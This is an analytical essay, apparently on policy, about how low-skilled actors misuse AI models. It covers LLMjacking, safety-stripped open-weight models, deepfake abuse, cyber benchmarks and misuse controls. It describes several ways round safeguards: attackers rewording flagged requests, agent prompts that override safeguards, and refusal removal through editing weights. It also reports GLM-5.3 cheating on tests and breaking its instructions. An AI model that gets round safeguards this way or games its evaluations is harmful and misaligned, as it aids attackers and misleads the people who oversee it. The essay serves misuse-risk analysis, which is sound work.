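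But the scoring may explain part of this result. A beginner needs more help than an expert, so the model contributes more to a beginner's attack, which raises the beginner's score. The correlation would then be low even if experts did far more damage. Guru and colleagues point out that the scores measure how worrying a case is and do not predict whether an attack would succeed. They also left out accounts with too little detail to classify, which may have removed many of the clumsiest users.

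The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. More low- and mid-skilled people were using Claude during live operations, not just to prepare for them. Anthropic acknowledges that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

The account holder with the maximum score of 100 was a hacking group that Anthropic caught in 2025 and linked to the Chinese state. It used about 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk users used at least as many. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude Code that let the model carry out long stretches of an espionage campaign by itself. It did plenty of upkeep on its own tools but none on the model. A state-backed group could presumably have run an open-weight model and avoided detection, but this one chose a commercial model and was caught.

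Other groups work hard to keep their access to the best commercial models. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes China-linked groups that pool accounts from several AI companies and use software to open premium accounts in bulk, often on free trials, so they lose little when an account is banned. The AI company maintains the model, but these users have to keep replacing their accounts, much as an armed group has to keep replacing its drones. A lone beginner would find this harder than a state-backed team does, although criminals can also sell the service to others.

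The sellers of Xanthorox offered it to criminals as an independent AI model, but the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that it relied on commercial services. The customers evidently wanted a model that no AI company could monitor, and the sellers found it easier to resell what AI companies already provided. Like the buyers of EncroChat phones, the customers had to trust their supplier's assurances.

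Malicious software is better evidence of what attackers choose, because investigators can find it on a victim's device whichever model it uses. PROMPTSPY, a program that spies on Android phones, sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and uses the reply to decide where to tap. Flash-Lite is one of Google's lightest models. Google offered far more capable ones, but reading a screen doesn't require them. This is one of the clearest cases of attackers using a less capable model because it was good enough for the task. They still relied on Google to run it, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind the program.

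Google reported in November 2025 that APT28, a Russian state hacking group, had used malicious software that called a model through Hugging Face's hosting service. Google's full report also describes QUIETVAULT, a program that searches for passwords and similar secrets using whatever AI tools the victim has already installed. Neither program included its own model. Even a modest model takes up many gigabytes, which is hard to hide on somebody else's phone, so this kind of software will favour vendor-run models for practical reasons that don't apply to a hacker working at a desk.

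State-linked groups are also beginning to use open-weight models. According to Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals*, a group that Google calls UNC6508, whose targets match Chinese state interests, ran one inside its victims' cloud systems. This gave the group free computing power and left less of a trail than a commercial model would have. The group has also been researching how to run open models locally. UNC6508 is a high-capacity actor, and it seems to have accepted extra upkeep to avoid a commercial provider's control.

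Ordinary criminals are at least talking about doing the same. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, users of Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could get round its refusals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. A threat analyst told Axios that criminals who used to buy purpose-built malicious models or stolen access could now make their own versions. But Jason Baker, a consultant at the security firm GuidePoint, said much of the AI-generated malicious code in circulation was not very good and attackers' skill had "not caught up with the desire" to work on a massive scale. Google was more worried by September. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that both criminals and state-backed groups were increasingly using AI to automate their attacks.

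### Using somebody else's model

Some attackers avoid both the AI companies and the upkeep by taking over a stranger's model, a practice security researchers call LLMjacking. In the summer of 2026 the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI server. An attacker's agent software sent it a complete set of working instructions, which the decoy did not carry out. According to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026), the model was instructed to look for new targets, break in, steal data and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human.

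Symantec's researchers say attackers use this tactic because the victim pays for the computing, the attacker stays anonymous, and AI companies have no attacker's account to ban. The victim also installs the model and keeps the server running. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reports that the researchers say none of the individual techniques was new, but that combining them in one agent lowers the skill other attackers need.

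Criminals have many servers they could take over. Sysdig (2026), another security company, cites a survey that found Ollama, the free program for running models, open to anyone on the internet on about 175,000 computers in more than 130 countries. Ollama lets beginners start a model in minutes, which also makes it easy for them to leave one unprotected. The count is a poor measure of how useful the servers are to criminals, since many of them probably hold small models on ordinary machines.

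Sysdig also recorded a case in June 2026 in which an attacker used an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool. Zenity Labs found three more cases, in which operators connected their own attack software to somebody else's model. In one, the operator first checked which models the server had, which suggests some interest in quality. The agent that Symantec caught, however, would apparently use almost any model that responded. The agent's instructions included passages meant to override a commercial model's safeguards, so its makers expected to reach some commercial models too.

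These attackers were willing to maintain scanners, attack tools and in some cases a network of hijacked computers, but not a model. This doesn't show that they were unable to, since even an expert might hijack someone else's model to save money and stay anonymous. Hijacking also takes upkeep, because an owner who notices can close the server at any moment and the attacker then has to find another.

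Some thieves seek out the most capable models. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports a Google warning about criminals who steal the keys to companies' paid AI accounts, and says that victims can face bills of $100,000 within minutes. Some of the thieves use the stolen access to run services of their own. Cybersecurity Dive likewise reports that hackers are deliberately targeting proprietary models. Because the victim pays, users of stolen access have no need to choose a weaker model to save money.

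| Case | Model | Who kept the model running |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude | Anthropic |
| Xanthorox | Commercial models | The companies that sell them |
| PROMPTSPY | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google |
| APT28's malicious software | A model on Hugging Face | Hugging Face's hosting service |
| UNC6508 | An open-weight model | The group, on its victims' cloud systems |
| Agent caught by Symantec | Any exposed model it could reach | The victims, unknowingly |

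None of the attackers in these cases ran a model on their own hardware. This could be because attackers avoid upkeep, or because those who run their own models are rarely seen.

Decoy servers could help show whether people who misuse AI prefer a stronger model or one without safeguards. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a decoy that ran on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap miniature computer, and pretended to be a powerful private server. It advertised a coding model with its safeguards removed, but had only 500 stored answers. Researchers could put up several such decoys, some advertising a strong model with its safeguards intact and others a weaker one without them, and compare how many intruders came back to each. That would come close to a direct test of preference, at least among people who steal access. Total traffic would not be enough to measure this, because most of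 the 127,000 requests that Symantec's decoy received were scans, attempts to use stolen keys, or probes for exposed files.

### Models with their safeguards removed

The number of modified models is growing quickly. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, whose weights have been altered to remove their tendency to refuse, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July. His count also includes models tagged "uncensored" or "heretic", so the difference between the two figures does not measure growth since May.

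Both counts depend on how uploaders name their files. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) instead started from a small set of models known to be uncensored and traced which others people had built from them or from the same training data. It identified more than 11,000, well above the later counts by label, although this method will also include some models by mistake. Many of the entries are copies, compressed versions or blends of one another, so there may be far fewer distinct tools than files.

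A listing doesn't show that anyone has done harm with the model. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a program for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the result is just "an answering machine". People use such models for fiction, sex chat and legitimate security work, or because they dislike a program that lectures them. Download counts don't show harm either. One model in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* had more than 19 million downloads, but automated systems can fetch the same file repeatedly. Hugging Face's users as a whole prefer small models, but that doesn't show which models misusers prefer.

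Some direct evidence of harm comes from *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, which traced uncensored models to hundreds of malicious applications, including some that write malicious code. It also found criminals on underground forums exchanging advice on building cheap substitutes for the malicious AI services that others sell. Some uploaders advertise their models for cyberattacks. Hugging Face removed one such model in early October but left others up.

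These files matter most because once one skilled person has removed a model's safeguards and uploaded the result, everyone else can download it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that there is a gap between doing that and distributing the result to everyone. An altered GLM-5.3 still needs as much memory as the original, so most people with a home computer can't run the most worrying listings unless they rent hardware. The small altered models run almost anywhere, but they are much less capable.

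### Sexual images

Sexual image abuse comes closest to the strong claim. Many of the people responsible are individuals with no organisation, little money and no particular skill. Most major image services refuse to make sexual pictures of real people, but good image models are small enough to run at home. A bad result also matters little, because the user can generate another picture.

For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute searched Hugging Face and another site, Civitai, for variants of image models that people had adapted to depict a particular person. They found almost 35,000, most of them on Civitai, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times in total since November 2022. That is about 430 downloads per variant, though a few famous people probably account for a large share. Women were the subjects of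 96 per cent of the variants. Some were celebrities, and others were Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Making a variant took only a good home computer, and using one takes less computing power. Many variants had descriptions that indicated a sexual purpose, but the researchers could not see what each downloader made.

More recent listings also target specific people. In June 2026 Transformer, the news site that published Stokel-Walker's article, reported that Hugging Face hosted tools for making fake nude pictures of a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet and other senior American politicians.

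The Oxford variants were built on both Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, and Flux, released in 2024. Flux makes better pictures but needs much more memory. Its main model has 12 billion parameters, which take up 24 GB at 16 bits each, while an early version of Stable Diffusion has about 1 billion and needs about 2 GB, which many ordinary laptops can handle. A variant made for one model generally doesn't work with the other. People who have a collection of Stable Diffusion variants or an old computer therefore have a reason to keep using the older model.

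Those are reasons to expect older models to stay in use, but there is little evidence that they do. The Oxford figures are total downloads over two and a half years, which favours models released earlier. Showing whether people were still choosing older models after 2024 would require monthly download counts for old and new models separately.

Evidence from child sexual abuse cases suggests that the most committed offenders switch quickly to newer AI tools. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it taken down, warned in 2023 that offenders could download everything they needed and work offline, where nobody would detect them. Its analysts found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, after video models had improved sharply. One offender complained on a forum of mastering one tool only for something better to come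 along. The charity counts only what its analysts find and confirm, so the true totals are surely higher, and some of the increase may reflect where they looked. But such a large rise is hard to explain if offenders kept using their old tools.

The largest burst of such abuse on record came from a company-hosted chatbot rather than a self-run model. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group critical of the company, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised pictures of people in 11 days, a count that includes pictures milder than nudes. Self-run tools had been available for more than three years by then, but abuse reached that rate only with a free, weakly restricted chatbot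 inside an app people already had open. On 9 January X limited the feature to paying subscribers, whereas the makers of Stable Diffusion could not have restricted copies already on people's computers.

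## Where a good-enough model is enough

Task tolerance is how far a task allows errors because failures set the user back little, are easy to see and can be followed by another try. It is high for making abusive images, since the person can see a bad picture at once and replace it in seconds. It is low for producing a virus in a laboratory, where someone can lose weeks to one mistake and never find out what it was. Unlike a rifle's tolerance, which is a property of the rifle, task tolerance is a property of the job, so the same model can be good enough for one crime and useless for another.

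### Long chains and repeated attempts

Suppose a job has 20 steps, a model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and nobody notices a mistake until the end. The job succeeds only if every step does, which happens 36 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power 20). At 99 per cent per step the job succeeds 82 per cent of the time, and at 90 per cent only 12 per cent. Small differences in accuracy per step become large differences in success on long unchecked jobs, so anyone attempting such a job has good reason to want the best model available.

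Checking reduces that advantage. If the user can spot each mistake and have the model redo the step once, a step fails only when both tries fail, or 0.25 per cent of the time. The 20-step job then succeeds 95 per cent of the time, which is higher than the 99 per cent model's success rate without checks.

Repeating the whole job can make an even weaker model useful. If a model succeeds in 12 per cent of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.88²⁰, or 92 per cent. But the user has to be able to make all 20 attempts and tell which ones worked, because on average 17 or 18 will fail.

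The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which is rarely true because a model has the same gaps in its knowledge each time it tries a problem. Suppose it scores 12 per cent because it always beats 12 targets in 100 and never beats the other 88. Twenty attempts at each target then have the same 12 per cent success rate as one. If instead half the targets are impossible and the model has a 24 per cent chance per attempt on the rest, 20 attempts at each target succeed on about 50 per cent of them.

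Published results for GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, are consistent with this. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 hacking tasks, noze reports that the model solved 105 in two hours and 130 in six. If each two-hour period had been an independent attempt with the same chance of success, it would have solved about 280 in six hours. One long run is not quite the same as three short ones, but the shortfall is too large for that difference to matter much.

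Attackers who will accept any victim can get around this by changing target instead of trying again. If the model can breach 12 per cent of targets and their weaknesses are unrelated, trying 20 different ones gives the full 92 per cent chance of at least one success. A spy who needs to get into one particular ministry has a 12 per cent chance, however many times they try. Criminals who will take money from any vulnerable target therefore have the most to gain from a mediocre model.

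### Hacking skills in tests

Much hacking work is tolerant in this sense. An attacker can install a copy of some software, attack it in private, and find out within hours whether the attack worked. In the September 2026 blog post *A year to fix security*, jyn warns that attackers can now run attacks "in a for loop", meaning repeatedly and without supervision.

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute compared open-weight models with closed ones. According to its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models had 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

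Part of the comparison used 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those that suit a technically minded beginner to those that normally require ten years' experience. Each model attempted each task five times. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 only got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly complete the attack.

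Compounding errors would produce a longer lag on the longer task, but a stall may have another cause. A model that failed at random would stop at a different step each time, and with enough runs one would succeed. If GLM-5.2 kept stopping at about the same step, something there was probably beyond its ability, and more runs would not have helped. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to keep a long plan going. It also treats these results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

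The open models were much cheaper. On tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed. An attacker paying for the model has hardly any reason to choose the expensive one for work that the cheap one does reliably. On the simulated network, however, one run of Opus 4.5 cost $85, as much as 71 runs of V4-Pro, but V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model below the frontier of its day.

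Spending more on a model can make up for some lack of ability. Lyptus Research measures the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model can complete. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports Lyptus's finding that five times as many tokens raised GPT-5.3 Codex's task length from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Task length has been doubling every 5.7 months, so the bigger budget was worth about ten months of progress. Lyptus estimates that open models are 5.7 months behind closed ones. If they respond to extra spending as GPT-5.3 Codex did, a user could make up the whole lag on some tasks, though presumably not on those the model can't complete at any budget.

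### GLM-5.3 and its twelve per cent

In September 2026 Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders that April because of its hacking ability. An exploit is a program or web page that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12 per cent, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. In a harder test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4 per cent and Mythos Preview 6 per cent, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero.

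Anthropic regards that step up from zero as crossing a threshold. Four successes in a hundred is thin evidence, since a model that fails a hundred times in a row might succeed two or three times in the next hundred. But the idea of a threshold is right, because retries can only help a model that has some chance of success.

Scores on the same benchmark vary widely depending on who does the scoring. Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3 was 54.4 per cent, against 78.0 for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got 61.1 per cent by taking the best of three attempts and giving marks for partial exploits. At Anthropic's figure of 12 per cent, three independent attempts would produce a complete exploit only about 32 per cent of the time, so much of the remainder must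 come from partial credit. An expert can often finish a partial exploit, but a low-capacity actor can't use one, so Anthropic's figure is the better guide to what such an actor would get.

In a more open-ended session, one of Anthropic's researchers had GLM-5.3 work on a copy of a popular browser for a day. With less than an hour of the researcher's attention, the model produced a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. That run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. jyn estimates that a machine able to run Flash at home costs $5,000 to $15,000, which is the price of several hundred such runs.

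These sessions show how little labour an attack now needs, but they are weaker evidence of how little skill it needs. Security researchers spent those few minutes with the model, and they know which targets are promising and when a result is real. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its conclusion, because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. The conclusion is still plausible, because CAISI, which has no product to sell, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released up to then.

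How far GLM-5.3 lags depends on the measure. Anthropic's exploit results put it close to a model announced four months before it. CAISI also found it about four months behind the best American models. CAISI (2026) had earlier judged GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, as AISI did on the short tasks. Epoch AI's longer estimate of the cyber lag compares GLM-5.3 with closed models on an index of about fifteen hacking benchmarks. Mythos Preview may explain part of the difference, since Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* places it about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on that index.

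Mistakes that look like successes are another problem for an unskilled user. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multistage attacks, but Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that it also cheated and, in separate tests, broke its instructions. Cheating may earn marks in a test with an answer key, but it doesn't help against a real target. noze cites a case in which someone had to sort through 759 program crashes, each a possible sign of a security flaw, to confirm only nine flaws.

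### Attacks built from published fixes

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), Epoch AI set out to imitate an unsophisticated attacker. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, the fix often appears in the browser's public source code before users receive the update, and a reader of the code can work out what the flaw was. GLM-5.3 used this information to successfully attack all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

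The $1,000 does not include preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, much of it on early testing and on building a realistic offline copy of the target. Anyone starting from nothing would have to spend some of that too, and would need to know how to do the work. But the preparation only has to be done once, and whoever has done it can reuse or sell it.

The six successes out of six were also not fully separate, because all the attacks on the most recent versions relied on the same additional flaw, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had not known about. Epoch reported the flaw, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make later attacks of this kind harder.

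Epoch also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, all of which failed. That would have paid for about a hundred attempts if each cost as much as one on Firefox. If each attempt independently had a 12 per cent chance of success, all hundred would fail only about once in 350,000 times. The 12 per cent is Anthropic's figure for a different and probably easier task, so the comparison is rough, but the failures almost certainly had a common cause. Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed, and they mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights have since been released.

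Attackers can also choose which flaw to exploit. In a separate study, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from 8 of 18 published Firefox fixes. At that rate, an attacker given an update with five unrelated fixes would get at least one working exploit 95 per cent of the time.

The standard for a good-enough hacking model keeps changing, however, because defenders use AI models too. Selected defenders with access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 came out. An exploit that works today may stop working once users install next week's update. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe argues that open-weight models matter more to criminals than the best closed ones, because criminals can use them privately at every stage of an attack. That seems right for attacks on the many organisations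 that are slow to install updates, but less so for attacks on quicker ones.

Failure also has worse consequences once the attacker moves from the private copy to somebody's network. A clumsy step can set off an alarm, and the defenders then close the way in and start looking for the intruder. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts, so its results probably overstate how well every model would do against a defended network, especially models that get through by trial and error.

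### Novices in a real laboratory

Mistakes are much harder to correct in laboratory biology, because cells take days to grow and a failed experiment often looks the same whatever went wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners overcome these difficulties. The study gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

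Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI models (5.2 per cent) and five without them (6.6 per cent) completed all three.

A difference of one person is not evidence of an effect, but the trial was too small to rule out a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 12 and 27 per cent. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical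 task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which makes a large effect unlikely but a modest one quite possible.

The help was clearest in cell culture, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55 per cent of the others. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance, but the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. DNA assembly went worse. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices seldom know enough to notice, so they had a long series of steps to complete with no checks. More practice with the models did not obviously help either, since heavy users did no better at cell culture than light users.

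The trial also left more room for error than real life would. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and unlimited attempts, and somebody else tested their results. A group working in secret would have to find the equipment and materials, and might have no reliable way to test what it had made. Hong and colleagues also simplified some tasks and never asked participants to combine the steps into one project.

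The evidence that tacit knowledge explains the low success rates is mixed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that watching a skilled person matters. But cell culture was supposed to be the task that depends most on a mentor, and more than half the people without AI taught themselves to do it. The models did worst at DNA assembly, which depends much more on information that people can write down.

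For that reason the result may not hold for later models. Analysing a DNA sequence is work on text, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised tools already make far fewer errors in it, and that their findings may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. For most of the trial, the strongest models available were from the generation of Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. Open-weight models generally lag by several months, so they probably caught up with those around the turn of the year. The trial therefore fairly describes what a novice could do with a model that anyone has been able to download for most of 2026, but it is much weaker evidence about the best models of December.

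### Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more resources than the people in the trial, including plenty of money, its own buildings and members with scientific training, one of whom had studied virology as a postgraduate. From 1990 its members tried to make botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, and later anthrax. They released these products several times in and around Tokyo, apparently without making anybody ill. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings. Years later, scientists identified the anthrax the cult had released there as a harmless strain of the kind used in animal vaccines.

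The cult learned very little from each failure. When nobody fell ill, the bacteria might have been harmless, too few, or dead before they reached anyone, and the members had no experienced colleague who could tell them which. Tacit knowledge matters most here, because someone who has done the work before recognises a bad batch that a beginner thinks is good. By contrast, a hacker whose exploit fails usually gets an error message and can try again the same afternoon.

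The cult did much better with chemistry. Its members made sarin, a nerve agent, and killed about 20 people with it in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and several colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study and concluded that chemical weapons were more accessible to the cult than biological ones.

Aum is only one group, though, and not all its mistakes came from a lack of tacit knowledge. Anyone who knew the literature could have told the cult that a vaccine strain would not work, and an AI model might now supply the same information. It is harder to imagine a chatbot solving the cult's production and release problems from a distance.

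### Fraud and fake images

| Task | Cost of a failed attempt | When the user learns that it failed | Can the user try again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a fake image | Seconds of computing | At once | Yes, without limit |
| Sending a scam message | Almost nothing | Within days, from the silence | Yes, with another person |
| Building an exploit on a private copy | From about $20 to $1,000 | Within hours or days | Yes, until somebody fixes the flaw |
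| Breaking into a guarded network | Possible discovery | Sometimes never | Often not at the same target |
| Producing a virus in a laboratory | Days or weeks of work | Late, often with no clear cause | Yes, but slowly |

Scammers can make do with a weaker model because they can always write to somebody else. If one message in 2,000 brings in a victim, 10,000 messages bring in five. With a model half as persuasive, scammers would need 20,000 messages to get the same five, and the extra 10,000 would cost next to nothing. Recipients also decide separately, so the attempts are nearly independent unless a spam filter blocks them all.

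Scammers can tolerate fewer model errors as a fraud goes on. Once a victim has been chatting for three weeks and is considering a large transfer, one absurd reply can undo all the scammer's work. Organised groups can have a person take over at that point, but a lone scammer who depends on the model throughout has more reason to want a good one.

Users can check images by eye, without expertise. An old model is usable when a task tolerates flaws, but that tolerance is no reason to keep using it when newer tools are also free to download.

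### Will better models supply the judgement?

Better models may supply the judgement and troubleshooting that novices lack, and then a task's low tolerance for error would not give protection for long. This has already happened in some hacking tasks. In Epoch's Firefox tests, GLM-5.3 diagnosed its own crashes and gave up on approaches that weren't working, which until recently took an expert. It came only two months after GLM-5.2, and noze reports that Z.ai used the same base model for both and changed only the later stages of training.

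A model can read software errors directly, but in a laboratory it depends on the novice to notice that something looks odd, describe it properly and send a picture. In the trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image. A better model can ask better questions, which would probably help a good deal, but it would still depend on what the user showed it. Automated laboratories could remove this obstacle by sending measurements straight to the model, but few low-capacity actors could own and maintain one. Most would have to use somebody else's, and the owner could refuse the work.

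The objection is strongest when it comes to time. A user with a 12 per cent chance per attempt needs 20 independent attempts to reach 92 per cent, while one with a 50 per cent chance needs only four. The better model saves a couple of weeks if each attempt takes an evening of computing, but it cuts the job from more than a year to three months if each takes three weeks of laboratory work. Improvements in models therefore matter most for the least tolerant tasks, and people planning such tasks have the most reason to seek out the best closed models, where a company can still refuse them. Once open-weight models are as good, a company's refusal will no longer stop anyone who can run one or rent one from a less careful host.

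## Where misuse controls can act

Several parties can intervene before a low-capacity actor gets useful help from an AI model. Developers monitor their own services, decide whether to publish weights, and train safeguards into their models. Websites decide which files to host, cloud companies decide whom to rent computers to, and governments restrict exports of some chips. Control over the user decreases roughly in that order, because each party does less to keep the model running.

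### Accounts and monitoring

A developer that runs its own model can refuse a request, record it and close the account. A banned user loses access at once and may struggle to return without spare accounts or stolen payment details. Much misuse still happens on models run by companies that could take these steps. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants use mostly closed models to plan attacks.

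Monitoring can be weak, though. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He carelessly edited his CV on a hacked server, and the security firm OALABS obtained his files. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and insisted he had permission to test the system.

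Ten flags in a thousand sessions should have been enough to find him, even though the rate is low. If each session has a 1 per cent chance of being flagged, someone who has 300 sessions has a 95 per cent chance of being flagged at least once. Deciding how to respond to a flag is harder, because honest security testers send the same requests. Suppose 1,000 testers and 10 criminals use a service, and its filters flag both groups equally often. A company that bans everyone it flags will then ban 100 testers for every criminal.

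Checking identity before giving access avoids some of this. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. A lone beginner would find it hard to pass as a security firm, but registration also makes stolen accounts more valuable because a thief with a real firm's login could easily pass as that firm.

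### Z.ai's two-week delay

A developer permanently gives up these powers when it publishes a model's weights. For models with dangerous abilities, AISI describes the resulting risk as "persistent and irreversible". The decision to publish is therefore the last point at which one company can withhold the model from everyone.

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights for about two weeks to finish security tests and strengthen its safeguards. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that the company planned to restrict the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

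The German news site KIberblick reports that GLM-5.3's documentation describes its hacking abilities as having grown faster than Z.ai expected, especially in the later stages of an attack. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks in two hours, while GLM-5.2 solved 29. Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but it became much better at exploiting them than the company had intended.

The weights appeared on 28 August. The delay gave Z.ai's partners time to test the model and gave defenders some warning, but it protected less than it seemed to. Z.ai had added screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so people who downloaded them got none of the other protections. While the larger model was still on hold, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller model that Anthropic's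 researchers later used to build a working Chrome attack in eight hours.

Z.ai had made GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, so another well-funded laboratory could have tried the same thing during the delay. Low-capacity actors lacked the means to do this, so the delay did hold them back, though only for two weeks.

Before publishing a model, a developer can also test what a malicious user could do with it. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as harmful as they could make it in biology and hacking, and used the results to decide whether to release the models. This is a better test than checking whether the safeguards work, because it assumes that someone will remove them.

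Such tests go out of date quickly. In July 2026, American and British government testers tried the open-weight Kimi K3 on 41 exploit-building tasks. It never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on 20 tasks on average. A few weeks later GLM-5.3 began building complete browser exploits, so the July result was no longer a good reason to think that the alarm about open models was premature.

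### Safeguards inside the weights

Refusal training, the usual safeguard in an open-weight model, does not remove the knowledge needed to answer a request. According to Stokel-Walker, the AI researcher Andrew Arditi and his colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused. Anyone who has the weights can change that part.

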